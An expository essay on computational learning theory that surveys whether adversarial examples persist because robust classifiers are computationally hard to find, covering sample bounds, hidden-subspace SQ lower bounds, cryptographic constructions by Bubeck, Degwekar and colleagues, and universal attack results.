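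*A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a post by Ilya Sutskever, points out that most learning algorithms will solve a problem given enough data, but that the amount needed is generally exponential. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, can memorise the right answer to every possible input. For functions of 100 bits, that means about 10^30 answers, more than any dataset will ever contain.

The big-data argument therefore holds for Blum and Rivest's kind of hardness, at least in some cases, but not for representation-independent hardness. If recognizing dogs in photographs were as hard as decryption, a billion labelled photographs and a larger network would not have helped. They did help, so the task must be easier than the worst case in its class.

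### Do natural tasks have a structure that makes them easy?

The main evidence that tasks that are easy to learn aren't rare is that similar training methods work for images, speech and text. This record is somewhat selective, since people hear about the tasks on which networks succeed and seldom about attempts to predict encrypted bits. Selection can't explain away the successes, but it makes it hard to judge what share of the tasks people might care about is easy.

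It is much less clear what the helpful structure is. Neither Gaussian inputs nor random weights are enough on their own, so the structure probably has to involve the inputs and the labels together.

Hoang and Guerraoui (2018) proposed that natural data have great logical depth. They conjecture that the shortest programs describing the universe take a long time to run, even on many computers at once, and that deep networks suit such data because their layers run one after another. This might explain why a good network has to be deep, but not why training can find its weights. Pseudorandom functions also rely on long computations to hide their keys, so depth alone isn't evidence that a task is easy to learn.

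Riccardo Zecchina offered another explanation in a 2016 talk, *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Artificial Neural Networks*. He suggested that simple search methods succeed because some regions of weights are easy to reach and robust, and that solutions there predict well. He studied particularly difficult learning problems. If real tasks also have such regions, we would still need to find out which property of the data creates them.

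In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to measure the structure that a learner with limited time can extract from a dataset. They call this epiplexity and separate it from what looks random to that learner. A rough estimate is the area between the learning curve of a network trained on the data and the curve's final level. If the labels or symbols are random, the error hardly falls and the area is close to zero. The area is also small for very simple data, because the error reaches its final level almost at once. A large area means that the network kept finding regularities for a long time.

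By this standard, animal pictures contain a lot of structure, but almost none remains once their pixels are shuffled. Finzi and colleagues report that the measure tracks performance on later tasks and helps explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. This is good evidence that natural datasets differ from random ones in a way that matters for learning. It is weaker evidence about computational hardness, because the estimate measures how much a particular network learned and doesn't independently explain why it could learn that much. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar are similarly careful about the modern theories they review, including the idea that gradient descent favours some fits over others. They call these theories lenses applied after the fact.

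The claim that many natural tasks are easier than the worst case has strong support, but nobody has identified a property of real data that provably makes deep networks efficiently trainable. Such a property must depend on the labels as well as the inputs. Suppose someone labels a large collection of photographs by applying a pseudorandom function with a secret key to each file. The photographs are unchanged, and a short program computes every label, but no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the labels of new photographs, however many labeled ones it has seen.

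## Could adversarial inputs persist because robust classifiers are too hard to find?

In May 2018, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proposed that adversarial inputs persist because robust classifiers are hard to find, even for the many natural tasks on which ordinary training succeeds.

### Five possible reasons

At the time, every known classification algorithm was vulnerable. Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons, and six months later Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, added the second one below:

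- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can compute its answers.
- An efficient robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too many examples.
- A modest number of examples identifies it, but finding it from them takes too much computation.
- An efficient way to find it exists, but nobody has discovered it yet.

Only one of these reasons can hold for any single task, but the reason may differ from task to task. The list is coarse because, as Degwekar and colleagues point out, it equates efficiency with polynomial time and ignores gradual trade-offs between running time and accuracy.

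The best evidence that a robust classifier for photographs exists is that people seem to classify them robustly, apart from occasional mistakes. This doesn't show that a computer could find such a classifier efficiently, because evolving human vision may have taken far more computation than any training run.

The record of attempted defences is harder to interpret. In 2018, the best defence for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, correctly classified fewer than half the images when an adversary could change each pixel value by around 1%. Accuracy on unaltered images was above 95%. In the 2019 conference version of their paper, Bubeck and colleagues reported that this defence was still the best for these images. But defences would fail this way if robust classifiers were intractable to find, if learning them required more data, or if researchers had not yet found the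 right method. Bubeck and colleagues therefore turned to theorems, and proved one result against the data explanation and another in favour of the computational one.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Suppose the task belongs to a known family in which every task has a classifier that is robust to perturbations of size ε. Bubeck and colleagues' method takes one such classifier for each task as a candidate and picks the candidate that makes the fewest robust errors on the training examples. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

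The proof is the counting argument for conjunctions, applied to robust errors instead of ordinary ones. If one of 2^1000 candidates makes no robust errors, about 70,000 examples of each class are enough to rule out, with 99% probability, every candidate with a robust error above α = 1%. If the best of N candidates has a robust error of β, the number of examples needed to find one with a robust error of at most α + β is proportional to (α + β)/α² · log N.

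None of this limits the running time. The method may have to test all 2^1000 candidates, and testing one candidate on one example means checking infinitely many nearby points.

Families of real tasks are usually continuous, so Bubeck and colleagues extend the bound by treating similar tasks as one. If two tasks differ only in a small fraction of their inputs, a classifier that is robust for one is nearly as good for the other. The same is true if the tasks differ by a small shift in every input, except that the classifier tolerates perturbations smaller by the size of that shift.

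This covers data close to the output of a generative model, a neural network that turns random Gaussian numbers into, say, images. The network must be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in its input causes at most a proportionally small change in its output. Rounding its weights to a fine enough grid then barely changes its output, and the grid contains finitely many networks. The logarithm of their number is at most proportional to the product of the number of weights, the number of layers, and a logarithmic factor that depends on the dimension, the size of the weights and the precision.

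For a generator with a million weights and ten layers that produces CIFAR-10-sized images, this comes to more than 100 million, ignoring constants. The sample bound divides that number by the target error, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. So the theorem rules out an exponential need for data in such cases, but it doesn't show that existing datasets are large enough.

A useful bound requires both a robust classifier and a small family of classifiers. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes a set of exponentially many points that all lie far apart. If the points are labelled arbitrarily, every labelling has a robust classifier, since no small perturbation takes one point near another, but a learner can't predict the label of a point it hasn't seen. The number of labellings is 2 to the power of the number of points, so its logarithm is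 exponential too.

For infinite classes of functions, the VC dimension can replace the logarithm. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary PAC learning, up to a constant factor, whatever perturbations the adversary may use. If some function in a class of VC dimension v makes no robust errors, a number of examples proportional to (v + log(1/δ))/α is enough, whereas earlier bounds could be exponentially larger.

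The learner must be improper, because Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. In its basic form, Hanneke and Shaeiri's method finds the function with the fewest robust errors for each subset of the training examples, then takes a majority vote of these functions. With 100 examples, this requires solving 2^100 search problems. Their theorem strengthens the case against the data explanation for any class that contains a robust classifier and isn't too rich, but it does not establish how long the search takes.

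### Two distributions that share their averages

To show that finding a robust classifier can be intractable, Bubeck and colleagues construct two classes that are far apart but look almost identical to a learner that doesn't know in which directions they differ. They start on a line with Gauss-Hermite quadrature, which replaces a Gaussian distribution with a few weighted points. With m well-chosen points, the first 2m−1 moments (the weighted averages of x, x² and so on up to x^(2m−1)) equal those of the Gaussian.

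With two points, the quadrature gives −1 and 1, each with probability ½. With three, it gives 0 with probability ⅔ and ±√3 with probability ⅙ each.

| Average of | Two points (−1, 1) | Three points (−√3, 0, √3) | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x⁴ | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The two distributions have the same first three moments, but every point of one is more than 0.7 away from every point of the other. With 10 and 11 points, the distributions share their first 19 moments, and the gap between them is still about 0.3. With m and m + 1 points, the gap is of order 1/√m.

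Bubeck and colleagues then blur each point into a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of about 1/m. As m grows, the bumps shrink faster than the gaps between them, so a value from one distribution rarely lands near a point of the other. The blurring leaves the shared moments unchanged and gives both distributions smooth densities, which the hardness proof needs.

### Hiding the difference in a few directions

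Each full input is a list of d numbers. The construction uses k secret perpendicular directions, chosen at random. Along each secret direction, an input's value comes from the m-point distribution if the input is in class 0, and from the (m + 1)-point distribution if it is in class 1. In all the other directions, both classes are exactly Gaussian.

Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by measuring its k values along them and checking which set of points most of the values are near. This classifier is also robust. For nearly all inputs, at least 90% of the values lie near points of the input's own class. Two such inputs from different classes therefore differ by about 1/√m or more in at least 80% of the secret directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between them is at least of order √(k/m). The classifier tolerates perturbations up to a constant fraction of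 this distance.

A learner that doesn't know the directions has to search for them. The simplest case has one secret direction and the two-point distribution. In 10,000 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction typically has an overlap of about 0.01 with the secret one. Each example's value along the chosen direction is then about 0.01 times its value along the secret direction, plus a large amount of Gaussian noise. The average, mean square and mean cube of these values match a Gaussian's exactly. The mean fourth power differs by only 2 × 0.01⁴, or 2 in 100 million, and detecting that would take over 10^15 examples. If the secret distribution shares its first 19 moments with a Gaussian, the first difference appears in the mean twentieth power, and the overlap multiplies that difference by 0.01^20, or 10^−40. So a learner gets almost no indication from the data of whether its guesses are getting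 closer.

The general proof covers every statistical query and works like the proof for parities, with secret subspaces in place of secret subsets of bits. Exponentially many possible subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the distributions they produce are almost uncorrelated when measured against the Gaussian. Any one query can therefore detect only a tiny fraction of these subspaces, and for the rest it cannot distinguish either class from the Gaussian.

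The proof limits the number of directions in which the classes can differ. More directions put the classes further apart, but they also make the distributions easier to detect, so k can exceed m only by a factor of about log d/log m. If m is d^γ for a small constant γ, the classifier tolerates perturbations of order √(1/γ). Ignoring constants, m = 10 and a tolerance of 4 would require 10^16 dimensions. The separation is an asymptotic result, so we can't use the theorem to predict what happens for inputs with a few thousand pixels.

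### An easy feature that a small change erases

The task described so far is hard even without an adversary, but real adversarial inputs fool classifiers that are otherwise accurate. Bubeck and colleagues reproduce this by adding one coordinate that reveals the label. The coordinate is 0 for every input in class 0 and a small number ρ for every input in class 1.

Suppose ρ = 0.1 and each input has 10,000 coordinates besides the added one. A simple linear classifier outputs "class 1" when the added coordinate is above 0.05 and does not use the others. An adversary may change the input by 0.1.

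| Input | Added coordinate | Classifier's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, unchanged | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Class 1, unchanged | 0.1 | 1 | Yes |
| Class 0, raised by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| Class 1, lowered by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The classifier is always right on unchanged inputs, but the adversary can always make it wrong with a perturbation only a thousandth as long as a typical input, which has a length of about 100. A classifier built using the secret directions could ignore the added coordinate, so the perturbation wouldn't affect it.

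Using the added coordinate more cleverly would not help. Suppose an efficient learner could produce a classifier that is robust to perturbations slightly larger than ρ. Then it could also solve the original task, which is hard. We would add the coordinate to each training example, using the known label, and run the learner. For a new, unlabeled input, we would set the added coordinate to 0. If the input is in class 1, this is a perturbation of size ρ, which the robust classifier has to withstand, so it would classify inputs from both classes correctly.

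The fragile feature can also be spread across all coordinates. Bubeck and colleagues do this with a Hadamard transform, which replaces each coordinate with a signed sum of all the original ones. The label then appears as a shift of ρ in every coordinate, and a linear classifier recovers it by averaging the coordinates. This version is hard to learn robustly when the adversary may change every coordinate by a small amount, the usual rule for images.

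The theorem for the complete task holds for all sufficiently small constants γ and ρ:

- Almost all inputs have a length of at most about √d.
- A classifier exists that is robust to perturbations of order √(1/γ), with an exponentially small failure rate, and about d examples are enough to identify one with a robust error of 1%.
- An efficient algorithm finds a linear classifier that is accurate on unchanged inputs.
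- For any perturbation size above ρ, an SQ learner needs exponentially many queries to reach a robust error of 1%, even with exponentially precise answers.

("Exponential" here means 2^(d^c) for some constant c > 0.) A learner couldn't get such precise answers from a polynomial number of examples, so the theorem gives it more information than it would have in practice. By letting γ shrink slowly as d grows, Bubeck and colleagues raise the tolerated perturbation to about (log d)^0.49. For a million dimensions, this is about 3.6, again ignoring constants, while the inputs have length about 1,000.

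### Is the task hard for every algorithm?

Bubeck and colleagues believed their task was hard in general, not just for SQ learners. They argued that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which don't use statistical queries, would probably need exponentially many examples, because the distances from a new input to the examples have almost the same distribution for each class. They also noted that the only known efficient algorithms for problems with exponential SQ hardness solved linear equations over finite number systems, as Gaussian elimination does for parities. They wrote that an efficient algorithm for such a problem about real numbers would be a remarkable breakthrough.

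Three years later, Diakonikolas and Kane found such an algorithm for a closely related problem with one secret direction (*Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, 2021). It works, for example, when the inputs' values along that direction are always whole numbers. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy some linear relation, and their values along the secret direction satisfy the same relation. Usually only one list of moderately sized whole numbers satisfies it, up to scaling. A standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices recovers this list, and solving linear equations then gives the direction. The full method also handles other discrete values and needs only 2d examples.

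The algorithm doesn't solve the 2018 task, because it works only when the noise is exponentially small. In 100 dimensions, the values must be exact to within roughly 2^−100, or 10^−30, while the bumps in Bubeck and colleagues' distributions have a width of about 1/m. Without the blurring, the one-direction version would be easy for this algorithm but still hard for SQ learners, because *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) proves that matching moments are enough for SQ hardness, even for discrete distributions. So an SQ lower bound is weaker evidence of hardness than it seemed in 2018. The blurred task still looks hard, though, and Diakonikolas and Kane report that reductions from lattice problems support the hardness of some related tasks.

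### From a constructed task to natural ones

Even if no efficient algorithm can solve the task, the theorem shows only that the computational explanation is possible. Bubeck and colleagues chose every part of the task to make robust learning hard, and the proof gives no reason to think that images or text have the same structure.

Robust accuracy also differs between the constructed task and real images. In the constructed task, everything except the added coordinate looks like noise to an SQ learner, so the learner's robust accuracy stays close to guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing is right 10% of the time, the best defence in 2018 did much better than guessing, though it got fewer than half the images right under attack. Photographs must therefore contain some robust information that ordinary training methods can find. The computational explanation could still account for the remaining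 errors if the rest of the robust information is hard to extract, but the theorem doesn't cover tasks where only some of it is.

In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues asked whether robust learning could be hard for algorithms outside the SQ model, and whether an efficient learner must succeed once a task tolerates large enough perturbations. Their follow-up with Lee addresses both questions with a cryptographic task. The 2018 paper also asked whether a similar hardness result holds for natural distributions. Bubeck and colleagues called this the most important question for their thesis, but expected it to be difficult because there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images looks like. The same problem affects the claim that no robust classifier exists. According to *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), proofs that adversarial inputs are unavoidable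 apply to Gaussian and other theoretical distributions, but we can't yet conclude anything from them about images or voices.

Later work has mostly studied simple distributions and simple classes of functions. Gourdeau and colleagues found that efficient robust learning can be impossible even in settings that look natural and simple. For example, they determined how strong an adversary must be to prevent robust learning of conjunctions without negations under certain distributions. They suggest that requiring a classifier to be correct in a whole ball around each input may be too strict, in which case some of the hardness comes from the definition of robustness.

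The 2018 task can be learned efficiently only through fragile classifiers. Lange and colleagues recently proved that, for Gaussian inputs, essentially no class of robust functions has this property. Robust functions here are those whose decision boundary stays away from most inputs, so that a random input lies within distance r of the boundary with probability at most Kr, for every r. Earlier algorithms could learn a classifier almost as accurate as the best such function by fitting a polynomial and using its sign, but the polynomial's boundary could pass close to a large share of the inputs, which made the classifier fragile.

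Directly penalising a polynomial for varying too much near typical inputs would involve computing its largest value within a ball, which is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead give the polynomial an extra variable a. Its values at a = r and a = −r serve as upper and lower bounds on the prediction anywhere within distance r of the input. These bounds are valid if the polynomial never changes faster as the input moves than it does as a increases. An efficient algorithm can enforce a relaxed form of this condition.

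The algorithm takes about d^(K²/α²) steps to come within α of the best accuracy when Kr is at most about α, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Known SQ lower bounds for ordinary learning of the same functions are nearly as high, so requiring robustness adds little to the running time. With K = 1 and α = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, so neither robust nor ordinary learning is practical with these guarantees. The proof is very new, and its central device came from a language model, though Lange and colleagues take responsibility for the result.

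This is compatible with the 2018 theorem. In the hidden-subspace task, the classes alternate about every 1/√m along each secret direction. With one secret direction, a truly Gaussian input would usually lie within that distance of the boundary, so K would be at least about √m, and the exponent of d would grow in proportion to m. The task has a robust classifier only because its inputs avoid the many boundaries between the bumps. For Gaussian inputs and a simple boundary, robust learning is about as easy as ordinary learning. Photographs are not Gaussian, and nobody knows whether a robust classifier for them would need a boundary as finely divided as the one in the hidden-subspace task.

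## What do the cryptographic versions prove, and do they suggest that natural tasks are hard?

The hidden-subspace task is provably hard only for SQ learners. In November 2018, Bubeck and colleagues described a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption is true. They also claimed that an efficient classifier for it could tolerate very large perturbations. In 2019, Degwekar and colleagues showed that the argument for this claim fails, and gave other tasks with both properties. They also proved a converse, that any task of this kind yields cryptography, and took it as a reason to doubt that image recognition is such a task.

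### Telling generator outputs from random strings

Both classes in the 2018 task consist of bit strings of the same length. The first class contains uniformly random strings. Each string in the second class starts with a random number x₀ and continues with bits that the Blum-Blum-Shub generator computes from x₀.

The generator works modulo N = pq, where p and q are large secret primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The starting number is a square mod N. It has four square roots, and exactly one of them is itself a square. The generator moves to that root, then repeats the process from there. After each move it outputs one bit, which is 1 if the new number is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 33 and x₀ = 4, the four roots are 2, 13, 20 and 31. Only 31 is a square mod 33 (8² = 64, which leaves remainder 31), so the generator moves to 31. The next numbers are 25, 16 and 4, so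 the string consists of the number 4 followed by the bits 1, 1, 0, 0.

Someone who knows p and q can find these roots quickly by working modulo each prime separately. To classify a string, they compute the bits from x₀ and check them against the rest of the string. A random string almost never passes this test.

Without the factors, taking the roots seems infeasible, but squaring is easy. A code-breaker who knows only N can make strings of the second class by picking a random square, squaring it repeatedly, noting the last bit each time, and writing everything down in reverse order. Random strings are easy to make too, so a learner that did better than chance would let the code-breaker distinguish the generator's output from random bits. The generator's security proof shows how to convert that ability into an efficient method for telling squares mod N from certain non-squares that pass all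 the easy tests. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no such method exists.

A counting argument, which Bubeck and colleagues call a volume argument, shows that a robust classifier exists. Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits and x₀ takes up 500 of them. The second class then contains at most 2^500 strings. Each has about 2^465 strings within 100 flipped bits, so these neighbourhoods together contain at most about 2^965 of the 2^1000 possible strings. Fewer than one random string in ten billion is that close to the second class. A classifier that answers "generator" whenever a string is within 50 flips of some generator output is therefore right about nearly all inputs of both classes, even after an adversary has flipped any 50 bits.

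In general, the classifier tolerates a constant fraction of flipped bits. In Euclidean distance, that change is comparable to the norm of the inputs and far larger than the one tolerated in the hidden-subspace task. With unlimited computing time, about n examples are enough to identify the classifier, because the secret has only about n bits. As before, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes the task easy when there is no adversary.

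### Why the efficient classifier is fragile

The volume argument doesn't provide a fast way to compute the classifier's answers. Bubeck and colleagues used the factors of N for that, but the factors only help with unaltered strings. If the adversary flips a few bits of x₀, the calculation starts from the wrong number and produces bits unrelated to the rest of the string.

The only known remedy is to try every set of bits that the adversary could have flipped. With 1,000 bits, there are about 1.7 × 10^8 ways to flip three, which a computer can check, but about 3 × 10^41 ways to flip 20. The search takes polynomial time if the number of flips is constant, but not if it grows with the length of the string.

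A cleverer use of the factors might work, but Degwekar and colleagues connect this to a long-standing open question in computational number theory. If the adversary deletes x₀ and leaves the other bits alone, nobody knows whether the factors help to tell those bits from random ones. So for larger perturbations, the 2018 task may be one in which a robust classifier exists but no efficient program can compute its answers, which is not the case Bubeck and colleagues intended.

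### A repair with an error-correcting code

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some of its bits have changed. A simple code repeats every bit five times, and the reader takes a majority vote in each group of five, which gives the right bit if at most two have flipped. Better codes spread the redundancy over the whole message. With a suitable code, the encoded message has length m, which is only a constant times the length of the original, and an efficient decoder can recover the original after any m/8 flips.

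Degwekar and colleagues combine such a code with a pseudorandom function F that has a secret key k. Every example starts from a fresh random string x:

- In class 0, the example is the encoding of x together with the bit F_k(x).
- In class 1, it is the encoding of x together with the opposite bit.
- In both classes, an extra bit in front of the encoding states the class.

On unchanged inputs, a classifier only has to read the first bit. Someone who knows k can classify robustly by ignoring that bit, decoding the rest and comparing the recovered bit with F_k(x). This works even if an adversary flips any m/8 bits, or 125 for m = 1,000. But the adversary can defeat every efficiently learned classifier by setting the first bit to 0, because the classifier then has to predict F_k(x) for a new x, which it cannot do better than chance.

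The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is the weakest of the standard cryptographic assumptions. Codes that can be decoded to a short list of possible messages could probably raise the tolerance from m/8 to nearly m/2, though Degwekar and colleagues don't write out that proof.

The construction is somewhat unsatisfying as an account of adversarial inputs. As Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge, the difficulty comes entirely from the pseudorandom function, not the perturbations. Without the first bit, the task would be an ordinary learning problem, already hard without an adversary.

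### A task that noise makes hard

Their second construction avoids this problem. It uses a linear code, which is the set of all bit strings that satisfy a list of parity checks. Each check requires an even number of ones among certain bits. Class 0 consists of random strings from the code, and class 1 consists of such strings with every bit flipped.

Without an adversary, a learner can find the checks by Gaussian elimination. These checks fully describe the two classes, so the learner can also generate new examples of each. The adversary flips a small random set of bits. The checks the learner found typically involve about half the bits, so even a few flips make their results look random. Telling the classes apart is then a form of learning parity with noise, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

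A robust classifier exists because whoever creates the task hides some much shorter checks among the long ones. Consider strings of 7,200 bits with 900 hidden checks, each involving nine bits, where no bit belongs to more than nine checks. If the adversary flips 30 bits of a class 0 string, at most 30 × 9 = 270 of the hidden checks come out odd. In class 1, all 900 come out odd before the attack, because flipping nine bits always changes an even number of ones to an odd one. At least 630 remain odd afterwards. A majority vote of the hidden checks therefore gives the right answer. (A code this small would be easy to break. The example only shows how the vote works.)

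In general, the vote tolerates about √n flips in strings of 8n bits, a much smaller share than m/8. The assumption is also stronger, since one-way functions could exist even if learning parity with noise were easy. But the perturbations themselves make the task hard. A related construction from lattices uses strings of numbers instead of bits and lets the adversary change every number slightly, much like the usual rule for images.

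Degwekar and colleagues consider these tasks more natural than the one with the pseudorandom function, because people studied noisy codewords long before anyone asked about robust classifiers. They add that this judgement is subjective.

### When no efficient robust classifier exists

In both constructions, an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to find. If we replace F_k in the first construction with a function g that no efficient program can predict much better than by guessing, the resulting task has no efficient robust classifier. Unlike F_k, g has no secret key that would make it easy to compute. A computer with unlimited power can still decode the input and compute g, so an inefficient robust classifier exists.

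This version needs no cryptographic assumption, because a randomly chosen g is almost always hard enough. But no efficient procedure can generate the examples, because that would require computing g. Degwekar and colleagues solve this with a one-way permutation f. They pick x first, then encode f(x) together with a bit that is easy to compute from x but hard to predict from f(x). This makes the examples easy to generate, but the proof again depends on a cryptographic assumption.

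| Task | Flips that an efficient robust classifier can tolerate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Generator outputs and random strings | A constant number, as far as anyone knows | Quadratic residuosity |
| Pseudorandom function inside a code of length m | m/8 | One-way functions |
| Code of length 8n with hidden checks | About √n | Learning parity with noise |
| Hard function g inside a code of length m | No such classifier, though an inefficient one tolerates m/8 | None |
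| Random linear code of length m, with about 0.1m flips | No such classifier | Parity with noise stays hard even after unlimited study of the code |

### From a hard task to a one-way function

All the tasks in the table that are learnable in principle were built from cryptography. The converse theorem shows that this is unavoidable, because if a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, in the theorem's precise sense, then one-way functions exist.

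The theorem has two conditions. First, some classifier R correctly classifies at least 90% of inputs from each class, however the adversary perturbs them within the allowed distance. Second, an efficient program P can perturb inputs within that distance so that every efficiently learned classifier gets at most 60% of them right. After P perturbs both classes, R can still distinguish them, because it outputs "1" for at least 90% of the inputs from class 1 and at most 10% of those from class 0. But no efficient test distinguishes them well, since such a test would be an efficiently learned classifier with more than 60% accuracy.

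By a standard theorem, two distributions that are statistically far apart but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish yield a one-way function. In the simplest case, the function takes a class b and a string of random bits r, uses r to draw an input from class b and perturb it with P, and outputs the perturbed input. The function is easy to compute, but inverting it requires finding a class and a random string that produce the given output. If the perturbed classes hardly overlap, the class found is almost always the right one, so an efficient inverter would classify the perturbed inputs correctly, which no efficient algorithm can do. When the classes overlap more, the proof needs some extra steps.

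The function has to be easy to compute, so the task needs an efficient way to draw labelled inputs. The task with a random g has no such method, so it can be hard without any cryptography. R can be slow, because computing the function doesn't involve running it.

The converse can also apply when efficient learners do much better than chance. Degwekar and colleagues note that it holds whenever α² > β, where α measures how far apart the perturbed classes are and β measures how well an efficient test can distinguish them. A classifier with accuracy a on two equally common classes corresponds to a value of 2a − 1. If R is 95% accurate, α is at least 0.9 and α² is at least 0.81. If efficient learners reached 90% accuracy on the perturbed inputs, β would be 0.8, and the existence of one-way functions would still follow. The converse can therefore apply to tasks like classifying photographs, where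 learned classifiers do find some robust information.

Some tasks would even provide public-key encryption. To send the bit b, the sender draws an input from class b and perturbs it, and the receiver decrypts it with the robust classifier. This works for the noisy codewords, with the same security proof as Alekhnovich's 2003 encryption scheme. The construction requires that anyone can generate fresh examples and that the receiver can create the task together with its robust classifier. A natural task would usually not meet the second condition.

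### Would cryptography from photographs be surprising?

Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if one-way functions, let alone public-key encryption, could be built from image classification tasks. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm for finding one probably exists and researchers just haven't discovered it yet.

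Most theorists already believe that one-way functions exist, so the theorem doesn't derive anything absurd from the hardness of robust classification. Suppose one program generates pictures of cats and dogs from random numbers and another perturbs them. If people could still recognise the animals but no efficiently trained classifier could, the two programs would form a one-way function. That would be a surprising source for one, because cryptographers have searched widely for hard problems, and the ones they trust usually have a mathematical structure that pictures of animals don't appear to have.

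Still, cryptography has come from problems that nobody invented for the purpose, such as factoring and decoding noisy messages. Servedio describes public-key systems by Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson that rest on the conjectured hardness of several combinatorial problems. The decryption functions in these systems depend on only about log n bits of the input. A rule can thus be very simple and still be hard to learn, so the simplicity of a natural task doesn't rule out hidden cryptography.

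The converse also isn't specific to robustness. *Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) shows that one-way functions exist exactly when some efficiently generated distributions are hard to learn on average, with no adversary involved. Ordinary learning of networks is also cryptographically hard in the worst case, yet training succeeds on images, speech and text. This supports the optimistic reading, since a similar argument made before these successes would have been right. But successful algorithms later confirmed that prediction, whereas Lange and colleagues still describe robust classification as far from reach for modern large-scale systems.

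A task can also be hard without being hard enough for cryptography, because one-way functions require average-case hardness. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives lower bounds for ordinary learning from NP-hardness alone when the number of examples is limited. If a similar result holds for robust learning, finding a robust classifier from a realistic dataset could be intractable, even though that hardness would not imply a one-way function.

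It is also unclear how to apply the theorem to a single natural task. The proof needs a family of tasks that an efficient program can generate, and recognising dogs in photographs doesn't obviously belong to one. The surprise that Degwekar and colleagues describe is therefore an informed judgement about what cryptography looks like. The theorem only shows what someone who rejects that judgement would have to accept.

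### Attacks that work against every classifier

Degwekar and colleagues also point out that their definition of hardness is strong, because it requires a single efficient perturbing program P to work against every efficiently learned classifier.

The first requirement is reasonable, because adversarial inputs that nobody can find do little harm. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* uses cryptography to construct a task in which an adversary with unlimited time can always find small harmful perturbations, but an efficient adversary cannot. The construction uses digital signatures, tags that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

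The second requirement is more restrictive. Practical attacks usually adapt the perturbation to the classifier, although some of the resulting inputs also fool other classifiers. If every efficient classifier can be fooled but each needs its own attack, the converse doesn't apply. Degwekar and colleagues don't know whether this weaker form of hardness implies any cryptography.

A result from game theory partly closes the gap. If each classifier that runs in time T has a successful attack, some mixture of these attacks works against all of them, but the mixture takes longer than T to run. A one-way function has to stay hard to invert even with much more time than it takes to compute, so an attack that needs more time than the classifiers it defeats isn't enough to build one.

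Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, worked out how much more computation such an attack needs. In their setting, the attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly changed one, and the defender may flag suspicious inputs. An attack succeeds only if it causes many errors and the defender flags its inputs about as often as ordinary ones. They prove that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has one of two things:

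- an attack of size about S that succeeds against every defender much smaller than √S, or
- a defence of size about S that holds against every attacker much smaller than √S.

Size means the number of gates in a circuit. If S is 10^12, the theorem covers opponents with well under a million gates. The guarantees are also modest. With one choice of constants, the theorem guarantees either an attack that causes errors on 10% of its inputs or a defence that may still get 25% of undetected attacks wrong. An attack can count as detected even if it changes the rate of flagged inputs by only 5 in 100,000.

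Głuch and colleagues regard both outcomes as good news, because either a defence exists or there is no point in looking for one with those resources. In the win-win result of 2019, the alternative to efficient robust learning was new cryptography, but a universal attack that needs far more computation than its targets doesn't provide any. The earlier paper *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) did obtain a cryptographic primitive from attacks that fool all defenders with comparable resources. It also used encryption that allows computation on encrypted data to build a task in which the attacker needs fewer resources than the defender.

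The 2025 paper uses only ordinary public-key encryption and shows how to add such an attack to any learnable task. Each input x gets a public key and an encrypted bit, which is always 0 in ordinary data. The correct label is the original label of x, reversed if the encrypted bit is 1. A learner can ignore the encrypted bit and still do well on ordinary data. The attacker encrypts a random bit instead of 0. Without the secret key, an efficient defender cannot notice the change or tell whether to reverse the label, so it is wrong about half the time.

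This works equally well for photographs if someone attaches encrypted bits to them and defines the labels accordingly. The attack depends entirely on the added bits, so it gives no reason to think the original photographs contain anything similar.

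## How hard are robust training, attack and verification for standard classifiers?

Theorists designed the tasks of 2018 and 2019 so that robust learning would be hard. Other results concern standard model classes, such as halfspaces, conjunctions and ReLU networks, where the question is whether requiring robustness turns an easy learning problem into a hard one. For halfspaces and quadratic rules, the answer depends mostly on how hard it is to find the worst perturbation of a single input.

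### Halfspaces

If an adversary can shift every coordinate of an input by up to ε, the worst shift changes a halfspace's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The halfspace is robust on a positive example if it gives the example a score above that amount. Adding a variable for each absolute value makes this condition linear, so linear programming can find a robust halfspace just as it finds an ordinary one.

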